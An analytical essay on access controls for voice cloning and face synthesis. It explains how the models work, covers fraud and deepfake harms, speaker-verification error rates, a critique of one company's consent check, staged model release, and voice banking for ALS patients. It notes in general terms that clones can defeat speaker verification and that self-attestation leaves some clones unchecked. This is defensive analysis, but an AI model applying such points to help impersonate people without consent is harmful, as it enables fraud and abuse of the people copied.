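# Access controls on voice and face synthesis: consent checks, approved uses, and what they show about restricting dangerous AI capabilities

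## What is being restricted, and the three questions an access control can ask

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to make a synthetic voice that sounds like them. Face synthesis uses a photograph or short clip of a person to make video of them doing or saying things they never did or said. Companies sell both as ordinary software for audiobooks, dubbing, training videos and entertainment, but many limit access. For example, a company may ask for a recording in which the speaker agrees to the copying, sell only to organisations it has vetted, or refuse to copy politicians' voices. Access controls are rules and checks like these, which limit who may use a capability, on whose voice or face, or for what purpose.

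AI developers now place similar restrictions on systems that could help an attacker break into computers or build a biological weapon. Those restrictions are new. Voice and face synthesis has a longer commercial history, with public failures and a few measurements, so it offers some evidence about what such restrictions achieve.

### How a system copies a voice or a face

Engineers made older text-to-speech voices by training a model on hours of one speaker's speech, and the model could speak only as that person. Current systems are "zero-shot", meaning they can imitate a speaker who was not in their training data. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one of these systems in detail.

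All the training happens before anyone picks a voice to copy. The Qwen team gathered more than 5 million hours of speech in 10 languages and converted it into numerical codes. In one version of the system, each second of sound becomes 12.5 steps, with 16 codes per step. One code carries mostly what the speaker is saying, and the other 15 carry acoustic detail such as the voice's timbre. A language model, the same general type of model as a chatbot, then learns to predict the speech codes that go with a text. Because the data contain so many speakers, the model learns how voices differ in general, and a new voice is a variation on patterns it has already learned.

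To copy someone's voice, a user supplies about three seconds of that person's speech and a new text. A separate network, the speaker encoder, can compress the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Alternatively, the user can supply the recording with its transcript, and the model uses the pair as an example to continue from, which preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation better. Either way, the model predicts codes for the new text in that voice, and a decoder turns the codes into sound. The smaller model produces its first audio after about a tenth of a second. The model doesn't need to be changed for each voice, so copying another person takes no extra effort.

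Some later research addresses finer problems. *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses the same two inputs, a text and a short reference recording, and aims to make the delivery suit the new text even when the recording is flat.

Face synthesis works similarly. A video model learns from large amounts of footage to turn random noise step by step into coherent frames. The user guides those steps with a picture, which determines who appears, and a soundtrack, which determines how the mouth moves. *DiTalker* (2025) needs one still face and an audio track. *SkyReels-Audio* (2025) also accepts a short video clip and a written prompt, while *Stable Video-Driven Portraits* (2025) transfers the movements in one person's video to a single photograph of another. *STARCaster* (2025) traces the animation of strangers from one picture to an earlier technique, generative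 adversarial networks, which typically warped features of the photograph to follow the motion.

The two capabilities are also merging. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), researchers added one small layer to a model that generates video with sound and gave the model a fairly short round of further training. They could then use a brief recording to choose the voice in the video.

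### Four harms, and benefits of different kinds

Impersonation fraud works only if the victim believes the copy. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) recounts the best-known corporate loss, in January 2024, when fraudsters used AI-generated participants in a video conference to get $25 million in transfers authorised at the engineering firm Arup. The FBI first counted AI-related scams separately in its figures for 2025, which KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. Those losses are about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses that PPC Land, a trade publication, takes from the same FBI report. The AI figures could overstate or understate fraud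 by voice cloning, since they include fake profiles and forged identity documents but leave out victims who never complained or never realised that AI was involved.

Political deception also depends on people believing the fake, but it harms voters as well as the person copied. In January 2024, a robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Once convincing fakes are common, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and no check at a cloning company can prevent this. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* calls this effect the liar's dividend.

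Synthetic sexual images harm the person shown even when every viewer knows they are fake, so labels and detection software help little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 2.2% of more than 16,000 people surveyed in 10 countries said someone had made such images of them without consent. Women and girls are the main targets.

Using performers' work without paying them can harm them without deceiving or humiliating anyone. A publisher that clones a narrator's voice without asking may label the result honestly and still deprive the narrator of the fee and the next job. The table of harms in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes defamation, psychological abuse, fraud and blackmail, but not this harm. Performers' unions and courts have treated it mainly as a matter of contract and property.

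Some benefits depend more than others on copying a real person. Someone who is losing their speech to illness wants only their own voice. An actor who licenses a copy is selling the resemblance, and a speaker who wants to address a foreign audience in their own voice needs it too. The uses that the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* names, virtual assistants and automated content creation, mostly need a pleasant voice that belongs to nobody, and Qwen3-TTS can invent one from a written description. *DiTalker* lists video conferencing, film and virtual reality, which include both kinds of use. A rule against copying real people without permission therefore doesn't affect users who need only an invented voice, but users who need a real person's likeness lose the whole benefit if the rule wrongly blocks them.

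### Who, whose and what for

Before a provider copies someone's likeness (their recognisable voice, face or body), it can ask three questions: who the user is, whose likeness it is, and what the copy is for. The answers are independent of one another.

Suppose a service has verified a customer's passport and bank card, and the customer uploads voice messages from a former partner. The service knows who the customer is, but not whether the partner agreed or what the customer wants the voice for.

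Or suppose the speaker's consent is real. An actor who believes the job is a telephone menu reads out a statement of agreement, and the customer uses the voice for a fake bank helpline. The check on the likeness worked, but it didn't cover the customer's identity or plans.

A declared purpose, such as making an audiobook, can be legitimate even if the narrator doesn't know about the project and the user is using a stolen account.

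Most controls in use address one of these questions. A business-only tier, which restricts sales to vetted organisations, concerns the user. A consent recording, in which the speaker says aloud that they agree to the copying, concerns the likeness, as does a blocked-voice list of people whom the service will not copy. Use-case approval, in which the customer declares a purpose and the provider accepts it, concerns the use. Self-attestation, in which the user ticks a box to declare that they have permission, gives the provider only the user's word. Filters on the finished output cannot replace a consent check, because the picture or sound does not show whether the person consented. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that a technical filter may be unable to separate consensual from non-consensual sexual content.

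### Matching a voice to its owner

For the question of whose voice it is, companies can use speaker verification, software that scores how likely it is that two recordings come from the same person. A service might compare a consent recording with the sample that the customer wants to clone. A neural network turns each recording into a speaker embedding, and the software measures how closely the two lists of numbers agree. *ReDimNet2+* (2026), which works on four-second stretches of speech, uses the standard measure, cosine similarity:

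$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two embeddings. The score is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls towards 0, or below it, as they diverge. Two recordings of one person never match perfectly, because microphones, moods and colds intervene, so the operator has to pick a similarity threshold, written ε, and accept every pair that scores at least that much. *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) writes the two resulting error rates as simple counts:

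$$\text{false acceptance rate}(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{impostor trials accepted}}{\text{all impostor trials}}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate}(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{genuine trials rejected}}{\text{all genuine trials}}$$

In an invented case with 1,000 pairs of each kind, software with a threshold of 0.60 accepts 20 impostors (2%) and rejects 30 rightful speakers (3%). At a threshold of 0.70, it accepts only 5 impostors but rejects 80 rightful speakers. With the same software, changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, and *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting voices from cloning, sets its working threshold there. A company can instead set its threshold according to which error it would rather make.

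NIST, the US standards agency, makes that choice explicit in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* of July 2025, which cover logging in to online services. A biometric check must let through no more than 1 impostor in 10,000, and should turn away fewer than 5% of rightful users. NIST tolerates the higher error rate for rightful users because they can usually try again or log in another way. Someone who can get a synthetic voice only by passing one company's check may not have those options.

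The same guidelines forbid using voice comparison for logging in. NIST's general cautions about biometrics, that they are not secret and that the false acceptance rate doesn't account for active impersonation, apply especially to voices. Its limit of 1 in 10,000 refers to "zero-effort" impostors, who make no attempt to imitate the target, so it doesn't cover someone with a cloning tool. The developers who added voice cloning to a video generator measured their success by cosine similarity on three speaker-verification networks, across 674 pairings of speaker and text, and outscored five strong competing systems. They were trying to raise the same kind of score that a consent check relies on. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another cloning system, lists attempts to fool speaker verification among the system's risks, along with impersonation and synthesis without consent.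 A false acceptance rate measured on ordinary recordings therefore understates the risk from an impostor who already has a clone of the target's voice.

### Restricted release before voice cloning

The idea that a developer might withhold a generative model for safety drew wide attention with a text model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says the company was concerned about fake news, impersonation in email, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The full model has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 124 million in the smallest. Before the full release, four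 research institutions studied the models under special arrangements.

The delay did not stop others from building similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich replicated it but decided against publishing, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI reported at the final release that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The pause may have helped, or the model may never have been much use to criminals. Solaiman and colleagues also conceded that the most capable actors, such as states, are difficult to observe. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

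*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, said the staging was meant to buy time. It proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that outside auditors need not fear losing it after an unflattering finding. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argued that staging was the wrong tool. OpenAI had controlled which files to publish and when, but a published file cannot be recalled, and anyone who receives it can pass it on or remove its safeguards. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it remotely. The developer can then set rules on who uses the model and for what, watch for violations, and withdraw access. Shevlane compares this with laboratories that print DNA to order and screen each request. A Google service, one of the chapter's examples, involves likenesses. It recognised the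 faces of only a fixed set of celebrities, and only for customers Google admitted.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. This reply is especially strong for voices and faces, because the person with the most to lose often doesn't use the technology.

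Solaiman's 2023 paper replaced the choice between open and closed with a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's site, available to other software through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Gating, the selection of users, can apply at several of these levels, but people who were not selected can still get access at all of them. Users share passwords and screens, and the files of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access. *Beyond Release* (2025) added that who can use an available system also depends on their resources and on how usable and useful the system is. Gating has since become a standard proposal for the most capable AI. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would leave simple systems open to anonymous users and reserve the most capable ones for vetted organisations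 and purposes. This covers the questions of who is using a system and what for, but not whose likeness is being used, which voice and face companies have had to work out for themselves.

### Judging a control

Every such scheme can be judged by what it blocked, what it let through and whom it wrongly refused, but the evidence for each has its own weakness. Usually only the company knows what the control blocked, and a count of refusals does not show how many of the people refused meant harm. The record of what got through consists largely of incidents that became public, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that embarrassment keeps many victims of fraud silent. A false rejection rate partly measures wrongful refusals, but it misses people whom a rule excludes before any check takes place, such as an individual who wants a product sold only to businesses.

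The remaining test, substitution, is whether a blocked user could switch to another tool that does the same thing. The restrictions on GPT-2 did badly on this test within six months. Substitution is even harder to prevent for voices, because the Qwen team published its models under a licence that lets anyone download and use them. A control can still be useful when a substitute exists, because the substitute may take skill, money or time that an impulsive abuser lacks. Solaiman defends even leaky gating because it still puts a barrier in the way. The height of that barrier depends on the next-best tool, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes many of the tools for making harmful fakes as free or cheap, usable without expertise, and open to anonymous users.

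## How a speaker-consent check works: the measured example of Alania-2

PatientDesk AI sells Turkish text-to-speech for telephone assistants and long narration. Its system Alania-2 can also copy voices. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alania-2* how the company checks that a voice's owner took part in the copying, and how often the check goes wrong. They work for PatientDesk, so the error rates are the company's own figures.

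Alania-2 makes two kinds of clone. An instant clone imitates a recording of 3 to 30 seconds at the moment the customer asks for speech. For a professional clone, PatientDesk first trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, on one to five minutes of one person's speech. The whole process takes less than five minutes. Only professional clones go through the consent check.

### The check, step by step

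The speaker has to read a Turkish sentence aloud in a web browser. The system draws the sentence at random from about three million combinations, and the sentence expires after 15 minutes. PatientDesk's speech recogniser, Duyu, has to recognise the sentence in the reading. The system also turns the reading into a speaker embedding and compares it with the recordings that the customer uploaded for cloning. The similarity score has to reach 0.45. PatientDesk's service also blocks synthesis of any sentence whose reading is still pending.

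Correct words show that the recording is new, because an old interview or voicemail will almost never contain the sentence on the screen. NIST calls the equivalent property of a login "replay resistance" and lists fresh challenges as one way to achieve it. The voice score then links the new recording to the uploaded ones. The public demo of Meta's *Audiobox* (2023), an audio generator, already required anyone who wanted to add a voice to speak a prompt that changed at short intervals.

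### What the test measured

Saygili and colleagues tested the voice comparison on 13 consenting speakers, using 84 pairs of recordings from the same person and 2,460 pairs from different people. They report a false rejection rate of 0.5% and a false acceptance rate of 0.45% at the threshold of 0.45. In one live trial, a different speaker's reading scored 0.20, and the system rejected it within three seconds.

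The false rejection rate of 0.5% is more precise than the sample allows. One error in 84 genuine pairs would be 1.2%, so 0.5% can't come from simply counting failures. Even if the software had rejected none of the 84, the true rate could be much higher than 0.5%. A check that rejected 3.5% of rightful speakers would still make no errors in 84 independent trials about one time in 20, because 0.965⁸⁴ ≈ 0.05. The uncertainty is larger still, because the pairs all came from the same 13 people and so weren't independent.

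The false acceptance rate is based on more comparisons and corresponds to 11 errors in 2,460. But 13 people form only 78 pairs, so each pair was compared about 30 times on average. Two speakers who sound alike could account for most of the errors, and a different 13 people might have produced far more or far fewer.

The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry group's rules for certifying biometric products, are a useful benchmark. They call for at least 25 test subjects at the loosest level of component certification and 245 at the strictest. Their assessments of false rejection are based on the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, so a small sample counts against the product, and they include failures to capture a usable sample as rejections. PatientDesk's 0.5% covers only the voice comparison, but a real applicant can also fail because the recogniser mishears a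 word.

All the impostors in PatientDesk's test were other people, not synthetic copies, and a voice match cannot by itself tell a live speaker from a copy. The FIDO Alliance tests deliberate imitation separately, with its own error limit. Even for ordinary impostors, the 0.45% rate is 45 times NIST's limit for biometric logins, and NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical device the user holds.

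### What the error rates mean for applicants

As an illustration, suppose a service receives 100,000 applications, 1% of them from impostors, and PatientDesk's published rates hold. The check would refuse about 495 of the 99,000 rightful speakers and accept 4 or 5 of the 1,000 impostors. If the false rejection rate were actually 3.5%, it would refuse about 3,465 rightful speakers.

Rightful speakers make up about a third of all refusals in this example. If only 0.1% of applicants were impostors, the check would refuse about 500 rightful speakers and 100 impostors, so five out of six refusals would be mistakes. A company that reported every refusal as prevented abuse would exaggerate more when a smaller share of applicants were impostors.

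The table below shows how a different threshold would change these outcomes. Saygili and colleagues give rates only for the 0.45 threshold, so the rates for the other two are invented.

| Threshold | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Rightful speakers refused, of 99,000 | Impostors accepted, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (invented) | 0.1% | 2% | 99 | 20 |
| 0.45 (published) | 0.5% | 0.45% | 495 | 4 or 5 |
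| 0.55 (invented) | 3% | 0.05% | 2,970 | 0 or 1 |

Raising the threshold to 0.55 would stop about 4 more impostors and refuse 2,475 more rightful speakers, or roughly 600 for every extra impostor stopped. Lowering it to 0.35 would accept 396 more rightful speakers and about 15 more impostors. The better choice depends on how much harm an unauthorised clone does compared with a wrongful refusal, which error rates don't measure.

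A refusal is only a minor setback for some people. According to *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, a help page from ElevenLabs, another cloning company, a user who has failed every attempt can try again after 24 hours or ask support staff to clear the failed attempts. Trying again helps someone who recorded in a noisy room, but it may not help someone whose voice has changed since they made the original recordings.

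Speaking style alone can change the score. When Saygili and colleagues instructed a synthetic voice to speak in another style, its similarity to its plain version fell from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80. A single threshold may also work less well for some groups of speakers than for others. NIST requires biometric logins to meet its false acceptance limit in every demographic group, and a test with 13 speakers is far too small to show that a system does.

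### Why instant clones have no check

Saygili and colleagues require the speaker to be present for a professional clone because such a clone reproduces the voice closely. In their tests with four speakers, professional clones scored about 0.11 higher than instant clones on similarity to the real person. For an instant clone, the customer only has to state that they have the speaker's consent, and PatientDesk stores the statement with the voice.

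It is sensible to protect professional clones first because they copy a voice more closely, but that doesn't justify leaving instant clones unprotected. An instant clone needs only seconds of speech, and a less exact copy can still deceive people. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that, for instant clones, only the user's statement "stands in the way of misuse", and they plan to add live verification.

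They also admit that PatientDesk doesn't yet watermark its audio with a hidden signal that software can detect, and that it has no specific policy on public figures' voices beyond requiring consent. The service labels every response as AI-generated, but the label is in the headers, the technical data that accompany the audio, so someone who only hears the audio won't know about it.

PatientDesk has done more to protect privacy in the check itself. It asks for separate consent to the biometric comparison, computes speaker embeddings in memory without storing them, and deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training.

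### What each design proves

A consent check could provide evidence of four things: identity (the recording comes from the person whose voice the customer wants to copy), presence (that person took part on this occasion), understanding (they knew what they were agreeing to) and willingness (they agreed freely). Common designs differ mainly in which of these they address.

| Design | Identity | Presence | Understanding | Willingness |
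|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | User's word only | None | User's word only | User's word only |
| Fixed phrase | Yes, if software also matches the voice | Weak | The speaker said a general statement of consent | Some |
| Statement naming speaker and company | Yes, if software also matches the voice | Weak | The speaker also said who would use the voice | Some |
| Random sentence | Yes, if software also matches the voice | Strong | None, unless the sentence mentions consent | The speaker cooperated |
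| Live recording | Yes, if software also matches the voice | Fairly strong | Depends on the words | The speaker cooperated |

A fixed phrase is easy to administer because every speaker reads the same words and software can reject a recording that departs from them. In OpenAI's phrase, the speaker says they own the voice and consent to its being copied. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3: Instant Custom Voice* requires almost the same sentence. You can't tell from the wording when the speaker recorded it or for which project. Microsoft has speakers state their own name and the customer company's name, which at least ties the recording to one customer.

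Requiring a live recording gives stronger evidence that the speaker is present, but it excludes some people. Descript, an audio and video editor, lets users record the consent statement in the software or upload a recording, an option it offers for speakers who cannot record there directly. If a check required a new reading, someone who had already lost their speech could not pass it, however clearly they wanted the clone.

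Alania-2 combines a random sentence with a recording made in the browser, which gives good evidence that the speaker is present. The evidence that the speaker agreed to cloning is weaker, because Saygili and colleagues describe the sentence only as random, and PatientDesk relies on the customer's statement that the speaker has agreed.

In *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, demonstrates a "voice consent gate" that puts the speaker's agreement into the fresh sentence. For each session, a language model writes a new statement of about 20 words in which the speaker consents and names the cloning model. It adds a neutral sentence with a variety of speech sounds. A speech recogniser checks the words, and the system then clones the voice from that same recording. The system therefore copies the voice that gave consent, even though the demonstration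 has no speaker-verification step. This link disappears if the developer changes the code to clone from other files. Hugging Face suggests comparing speaker embeddings as a future improvement, recommends recording directly from a microphone, and says the design is "not foolproof".

### Matching a voice and obtaining consent

None of these designs proves informed consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines as consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of making the decision. A recording of the right voice saying the right words doesn't show that any of these conditions was met. An employee may read the statement because a manager is standing nearby, and a speaker may repeat "synthetic voice model" without knowing what one can do. The encyclopedia also describes consent as permission to do a particular thing "under a certain description",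 so a person can agree to one use of a recording and not to another.

The dispute over Scotland's train announcements concerned this point. In 2021 the voiceover artist Gayanne Potter made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a speech technology company. Potter told BBC News, in *'Stop using my voice'*, that the company had said they were for accessibility and e-learning software. ScotRail, the train operator, later introduced an AI announcer called Iona, which Potter said ReadSpeaker had trained on her voice. ReadSpeaker said it had a contract to use the voice, according to STV News' *Actress says ScotRail's new AI announcer uses her voice data without permission*. Claridge (2025), in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer*, reports that Potter had not known the contract allowed the later AI use, and that ScotRail eventually switched to an employee's voice. A speaker match would not have detected a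 problem, because Potter had made the recordings herself.

*PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025), a study of voice actors, describes a similar case in which a narrator signed an audiobook contract and only later discovered a clause that allowed the publisher to clone the narrator's voice.

The extent of a company's duty to make sure speakers understand what they consent to is debatable. The encyclopedia discusses the view that a person's consent can count even if they didn't understand, as long as they had a fair chance to. A doctor who has explained a treatment in simple terms may not be to blame if the patient didn't listen. A cloning company could say the same about a speaker who skipped a clear explanation. But this defence requires an actual explanation, and a clause that a narrator finds after signing hardly counts as one.

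In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) make a broader objection, which they call the scope problem. A voice actor may allow a company to use recordings for audiobooks, but the resulting model could also produce political endorsements or financial advice in the actor's voice. They argue that consent to everything the model might produce cannot be informed, because nobody can foresee it all. That standard may be too demanding. A narrator who agrees to voice a publisher's novels hasn't read every future one, yet the agreement is meaningful because it has limits. The consent checks here set few such limits. A speaker who passes PatientDesk's check has not approved a list of uses, and the check does not cover what the customer later types.

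People may also need to withdraw their consent. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that European data protection law lets them do so at any time, but that removing one person's influence from a trained model is very hard. The difficulty depends on the technology. PatientDesk keeps each professional clone as an adapter separate from the shared model, so deleting one voice shouldn't require retraining the others. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes a commercial platform on which the person cloned can request removal of their voice at any time. However, deleting a voice doesn't remove audio that customers have already published, and the right to withdraw does little for people who don't know where their voice is being used. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), a study of how people react to familiar cloned voices, therefore calls for ways to give,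 track, update and retract consent.

### Checking who is using a synthetic voice

A consent check happens once, but a customer can use the clone many times afterwards. In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, Gerstner (2026), a researcher at the US National Security Agency, explores a way to check each later use. Gerstner assumes the audio is synthetic and asks whether the person behind it has the right to use that voice.

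The method applies to systems that change one person's speech into another person's voice. The person talking, whom Gerstner calls the driver, supplies the words and the manner of speaking, and a reference recording supplies the sound of the voice. Drivers are authorised only when they use a copy of their own voice. Because the output sounds like the same person whoever is driving, the software has to recognise the driver by habits of speech.

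To test the idea, Gerstner took recordings of 46 people on video calls and had each person drive a copy of their own voice and copies of the other 45. This produced 1,899 clips of people driving their own voices and 74,331 of people driving someone else's. An existing speaker-verification model, TitaNet, failed when Gerstner gave it only examples of people driving their own voices, because it relied on the sound of the voice and so accepted clips in which someone else was driving.

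Gerstner then trained TitaNet further on 40 of the people, so that it grouped clips by driver regardless of the voice each clip imitated. The model then identified drivers better than before among the six people left out of this training. Gerstner calls the results promising but preliminary. Six people are too few to estimate how often such a check would fail in use.

In a separate test, the unmodified TitaNet tried to tell real speech from synthetic speech by comparing clips with verified recordings of the supposed speaker. The clips were of 58 celebrities and politicians, and many were deepfakes from the internet. On average, TitaNet rated a randomly chosen real clip as more similar to the speaker than a randomly chosen fake about 91% of the time. Voice similarity can therefore help detect fakes, but it produces too many errors to be relied on alone.

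Fingerprinting a driver also needs a sample from the authorised user, and some people have few distinctive habits of speech. The method could suit video calls in which people speak through a synthetic version of their own voice, but with a text-to-speech system such as Alania-2, the customer types the words, so there is no speech to analyse.

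## Voice banking for people with ALS and others losing their speech

Consent checks that require people to read a sentence aloud are hardest for those who are losing their speech, who also have some of the strongest reasons to want a copy of their own voice. Many of them have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), known in Britain as motor neurone disease (MND), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Cave and Bloch (2020), in *Voice banking in MND*, give a typical life expectancy of two to three years from the first symptoms.

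ALS weakens the muscles of the mouth, throat and tongue, which makes speech slurred or quiet, a condition called dysarthria. The disease begins in these muscles in about 20–30% of cases, according to *Voice signals database of ALS patients with different dysarthria severity*, and usually reaches them later in the rest. The MND Association's *Voice banking for motor neurone disease* reports that speech changes in over 80% of patients. *Communication Support for People with ALS*, a review, cites a Nebraska database in which about 95% of patients became unable to speak before they died.

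Many then type on a communication device, using a keyboard, a switch or their eye movements, and the device reads the text aloud, normally in a stock voice. Voice banking replaces the stock voice with a synthetic copy of the patient's own, which can say anything the patient types. Message banking stores recordings of the patient. A banked "I love you" or a laugh keeps its real intonation, but the device can play only what the patient recorded. KFF Health News' *Cancer Stole Her Voice* describes how Sonya Sotinsky did both. She recorded phrases such as "Happy birthday" before surgeons removed her tongue and voice box, and later had an AI voice made from past recordings for everything else.

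### From 1,600 sentences to 15 seconds

In 2010 the Scottish company CereProc made a synthetic voice for the film critic Roger Ebert, who had lost his speech to throat cancer. *Making my voice and owning its future* explains that this was possible because Ebert's work in broadcasting had left hours of high-quality recordings. Other patients had to read a long script while they still could. The table shows how much less speech people now need to record, using figures from Cave and Bloch, the MND Association's *Voice banking services* (2025) and the companies.

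| Date | Service | Recording needed | Accepts old recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | ModelTalker | 1,600 sentences | No |
| 2019 | Acapela | 350 phrases | No |
| 2023 | Apple Personal Voice | 15 minutes of prompts | No |
| Early 2024 | OpenAI Voice Engine (pilot) | 15 seconds | Yes |
| October 2025 | Acapela | 50 phrases, about 10 minutes | No |
| October 2025 | SpeakUnique | 125 sentences, or 2 minutes of old audio | Yes |
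| October 2025 | ElevenLabs | 30 seconds for an instant clone, 10 minutes for a professional one | Yes |
| Late 2025 | Apple Personal Voice, newer iPhones | 10 phrases | No |

The last column matters more to patients than the length of the script. The script-based services copy the voice as it is on the day of recording, so slurred speech produces a slurred synthetic voice. A service that accepts old recordings can recreate the voice from before the illness. But it also loses a safeguard, because anyone could have supplied a folder of old voicemails, while a person who has read 1,600 sentences into a microphone for a voice-banking company has obviously taken part.

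Apple's Personal Voice keeps that safeguard. When Apple introduced it in 2023, users read randomly chosen prompts aloud until they had recorded 15 minutes of audio (MacRumors, *Apple Highlights iPhone Feature That Lets You Preserve Your Own Voice*, 2023). The phone builds the voice, so no company has to approve an application. In May 2025 Apple announced that the phone would create the voice in under a minute instead of 15 minutes (MacRumors, *iOS 19 Will Improve iPhone Feature That Lets You Preserve Your Voice*, 2025), and 9to5Mac quotes Apple's figure of 10 phrases. Older phones may not benefit. In *interesting observation with personal voice if non-ai enabled phone is used*, a post on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, Karok (2025) found that an iPhone 14 Pro Max still asked for 150 phrases. Personal Voice also supports few languages (the MND Association lists English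 and Mandarin), and people who can no longer read a prompt aloud can't use it to create a voice.

### How many patients bank a voice

Judge and Hayton (2022), in *Voice Banking for Individuals living with MND*, reviewed the case notes of 62 patients of neurological services in Sheffield in 2018 and 2019. The city had a dedicated voice-banking service, which lent out laptops and headsets and sent an assistant for up to six sessions of about an hour. Even so, voice banking did not appear in the notes of 36 patients. Sixteen patients tried it and 15 finished. By the end of the review, six of the 15 were using their own synthetic voice on a device, and the other nine could still speak well enough not to need it. Another 16 patients were using a device with a stock voice, some because their speech had already failed when they were referred.

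The patients who finished banking their voices took 20 weeks on average, with a range of about 7 to 65 weeks, which is a long time with a disease that can affect speech within months. Most of those without a banked voice had apparently never discussed voice banking with a therapist, and no access control had stopped them from doing it. These figures come from one small service and predate the short recordings now available, and therapists may have had some discussions that they didn't write down.

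Patients who will lose their voice to surgery, rather than gradually, must record it before the operation. *Implementing a Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis System* cites a study of 61 people awaiting removal of the larynx. The researchers judged 31 unsuitable for recording because their voices were already poor or they could not cooperate enough. Of the remaining 30, 18 completed the recordings.

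Some patients bank their voices too late because they hear about it only after their speech has changed. Doctors tend to refer them to a speech therapist once there is a problem to treat. Others know about voice banking but can't face it. Ian Barry, an Australian film director, first slurred his words in 2008 and heard about voice banking from his speech pathologist in 2024. In *Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025), he blames both late referral and his own denial. His first attempt, with 50 phrases, gave him a synthetic voice as slow and blurred as his real one. In 2025 he used ElevenLabs to rebuild his earlier voice from old interviews, and he used it to deliver an eight-minute statement to a parliamentary inquiry. He noticed that people interrupted him less when he used the rebuilt voice.

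### What a banked voice does for patients and families

Cave and Bloch interviewed 12 people with motor neurone disease and 9 of their relatives in 2018 and 2019. Nine of the patients had decided to bank their voices, mainly to preserve their identity. One said, "The voice helps me retain something of me." Several expected family and colleagues to be more at ease with a familiar voice, and some saw recording as a way of fighting back. Relatives mostly agreed, though one wondered what benefit the commitment would bring.

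The three who declined also had reasons related to identity. One did not want a copy of a voice that had already changed. Another thought the copy would not sound like him and was not worth the effort for the time he had left. The third was not ready to think about losing her speech and preferred to record videos for her family.

All 12 patients could still speak, so the interviews show what they hoped for, not how well the voices worked in use. Cave also ran the MND Association's voice-banking project, as the paper acknowledges. There is little evidence from actual use. *Voice banking*, guidance from the Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT), found no studies that quantitatively compared personal and stock synthetic voices in daily life. Australian researchers registered a study of acceptability and use in 2024 (ANZCTR's *Investigating Acceptability and Usage of Voice Banking*).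 In *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, a small study of patients having tongue-cancer surgery, patients and relatives rated the cloned voices highest for identity and trust and lower for naturalness and similarity. A familiar voice also doesn't make typing faster, and Barry still calls the keyboard a frustrating barrier.

### The Lifespan pilot

In August 2023, doctors in Rhode Island removed a tumour near the brain stem of Alexis Bogan, who was about 20. The operation damaged her tongue muscles and vocal cords, and afterwards even her family struggled to understand her. *Meet the 21-year-old woman who lost her voice to disease* (O'Brien, 2024) describes how she got a synthetic version of her old voice.

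OpenAI had not released Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, to the public, and was looking for medical uses. It approached two doctors at the Lifespan hospital group, Fatima Mirza and Rohaid Ali, and a colleague suggested Bogan. She found a school-project video of herself explaining how to make a pasta salad. She was 15 when she made it, according to Government Technology's *Can AI give someone back their voice when they lose it?* The doctors used only 15 seconds of the video, because kitchen noise spoiled other parts and because they wanted to know whether such a short sample would be enough, since a future patient might have only a voicemail. In April 2024 they gave Bogan a phone app that only she can use, and she was soon using it about 40 times a day.

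Mirza (2024), in *AI Grand Rounds*, describes this as the first such use of Voice Engine. One success shows that the method can work, but not how often. The doctors have since begun cloning the voices of other patients in the state.

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) lists conditions for partners, who had to obtain explicit, informed consent from the original speaker and could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. Bogan's doctors could meet the first condition by talking to her. They knew who she was, why she wanted the voice and where the recording came from, which is better evidence of consent than any similarity score.

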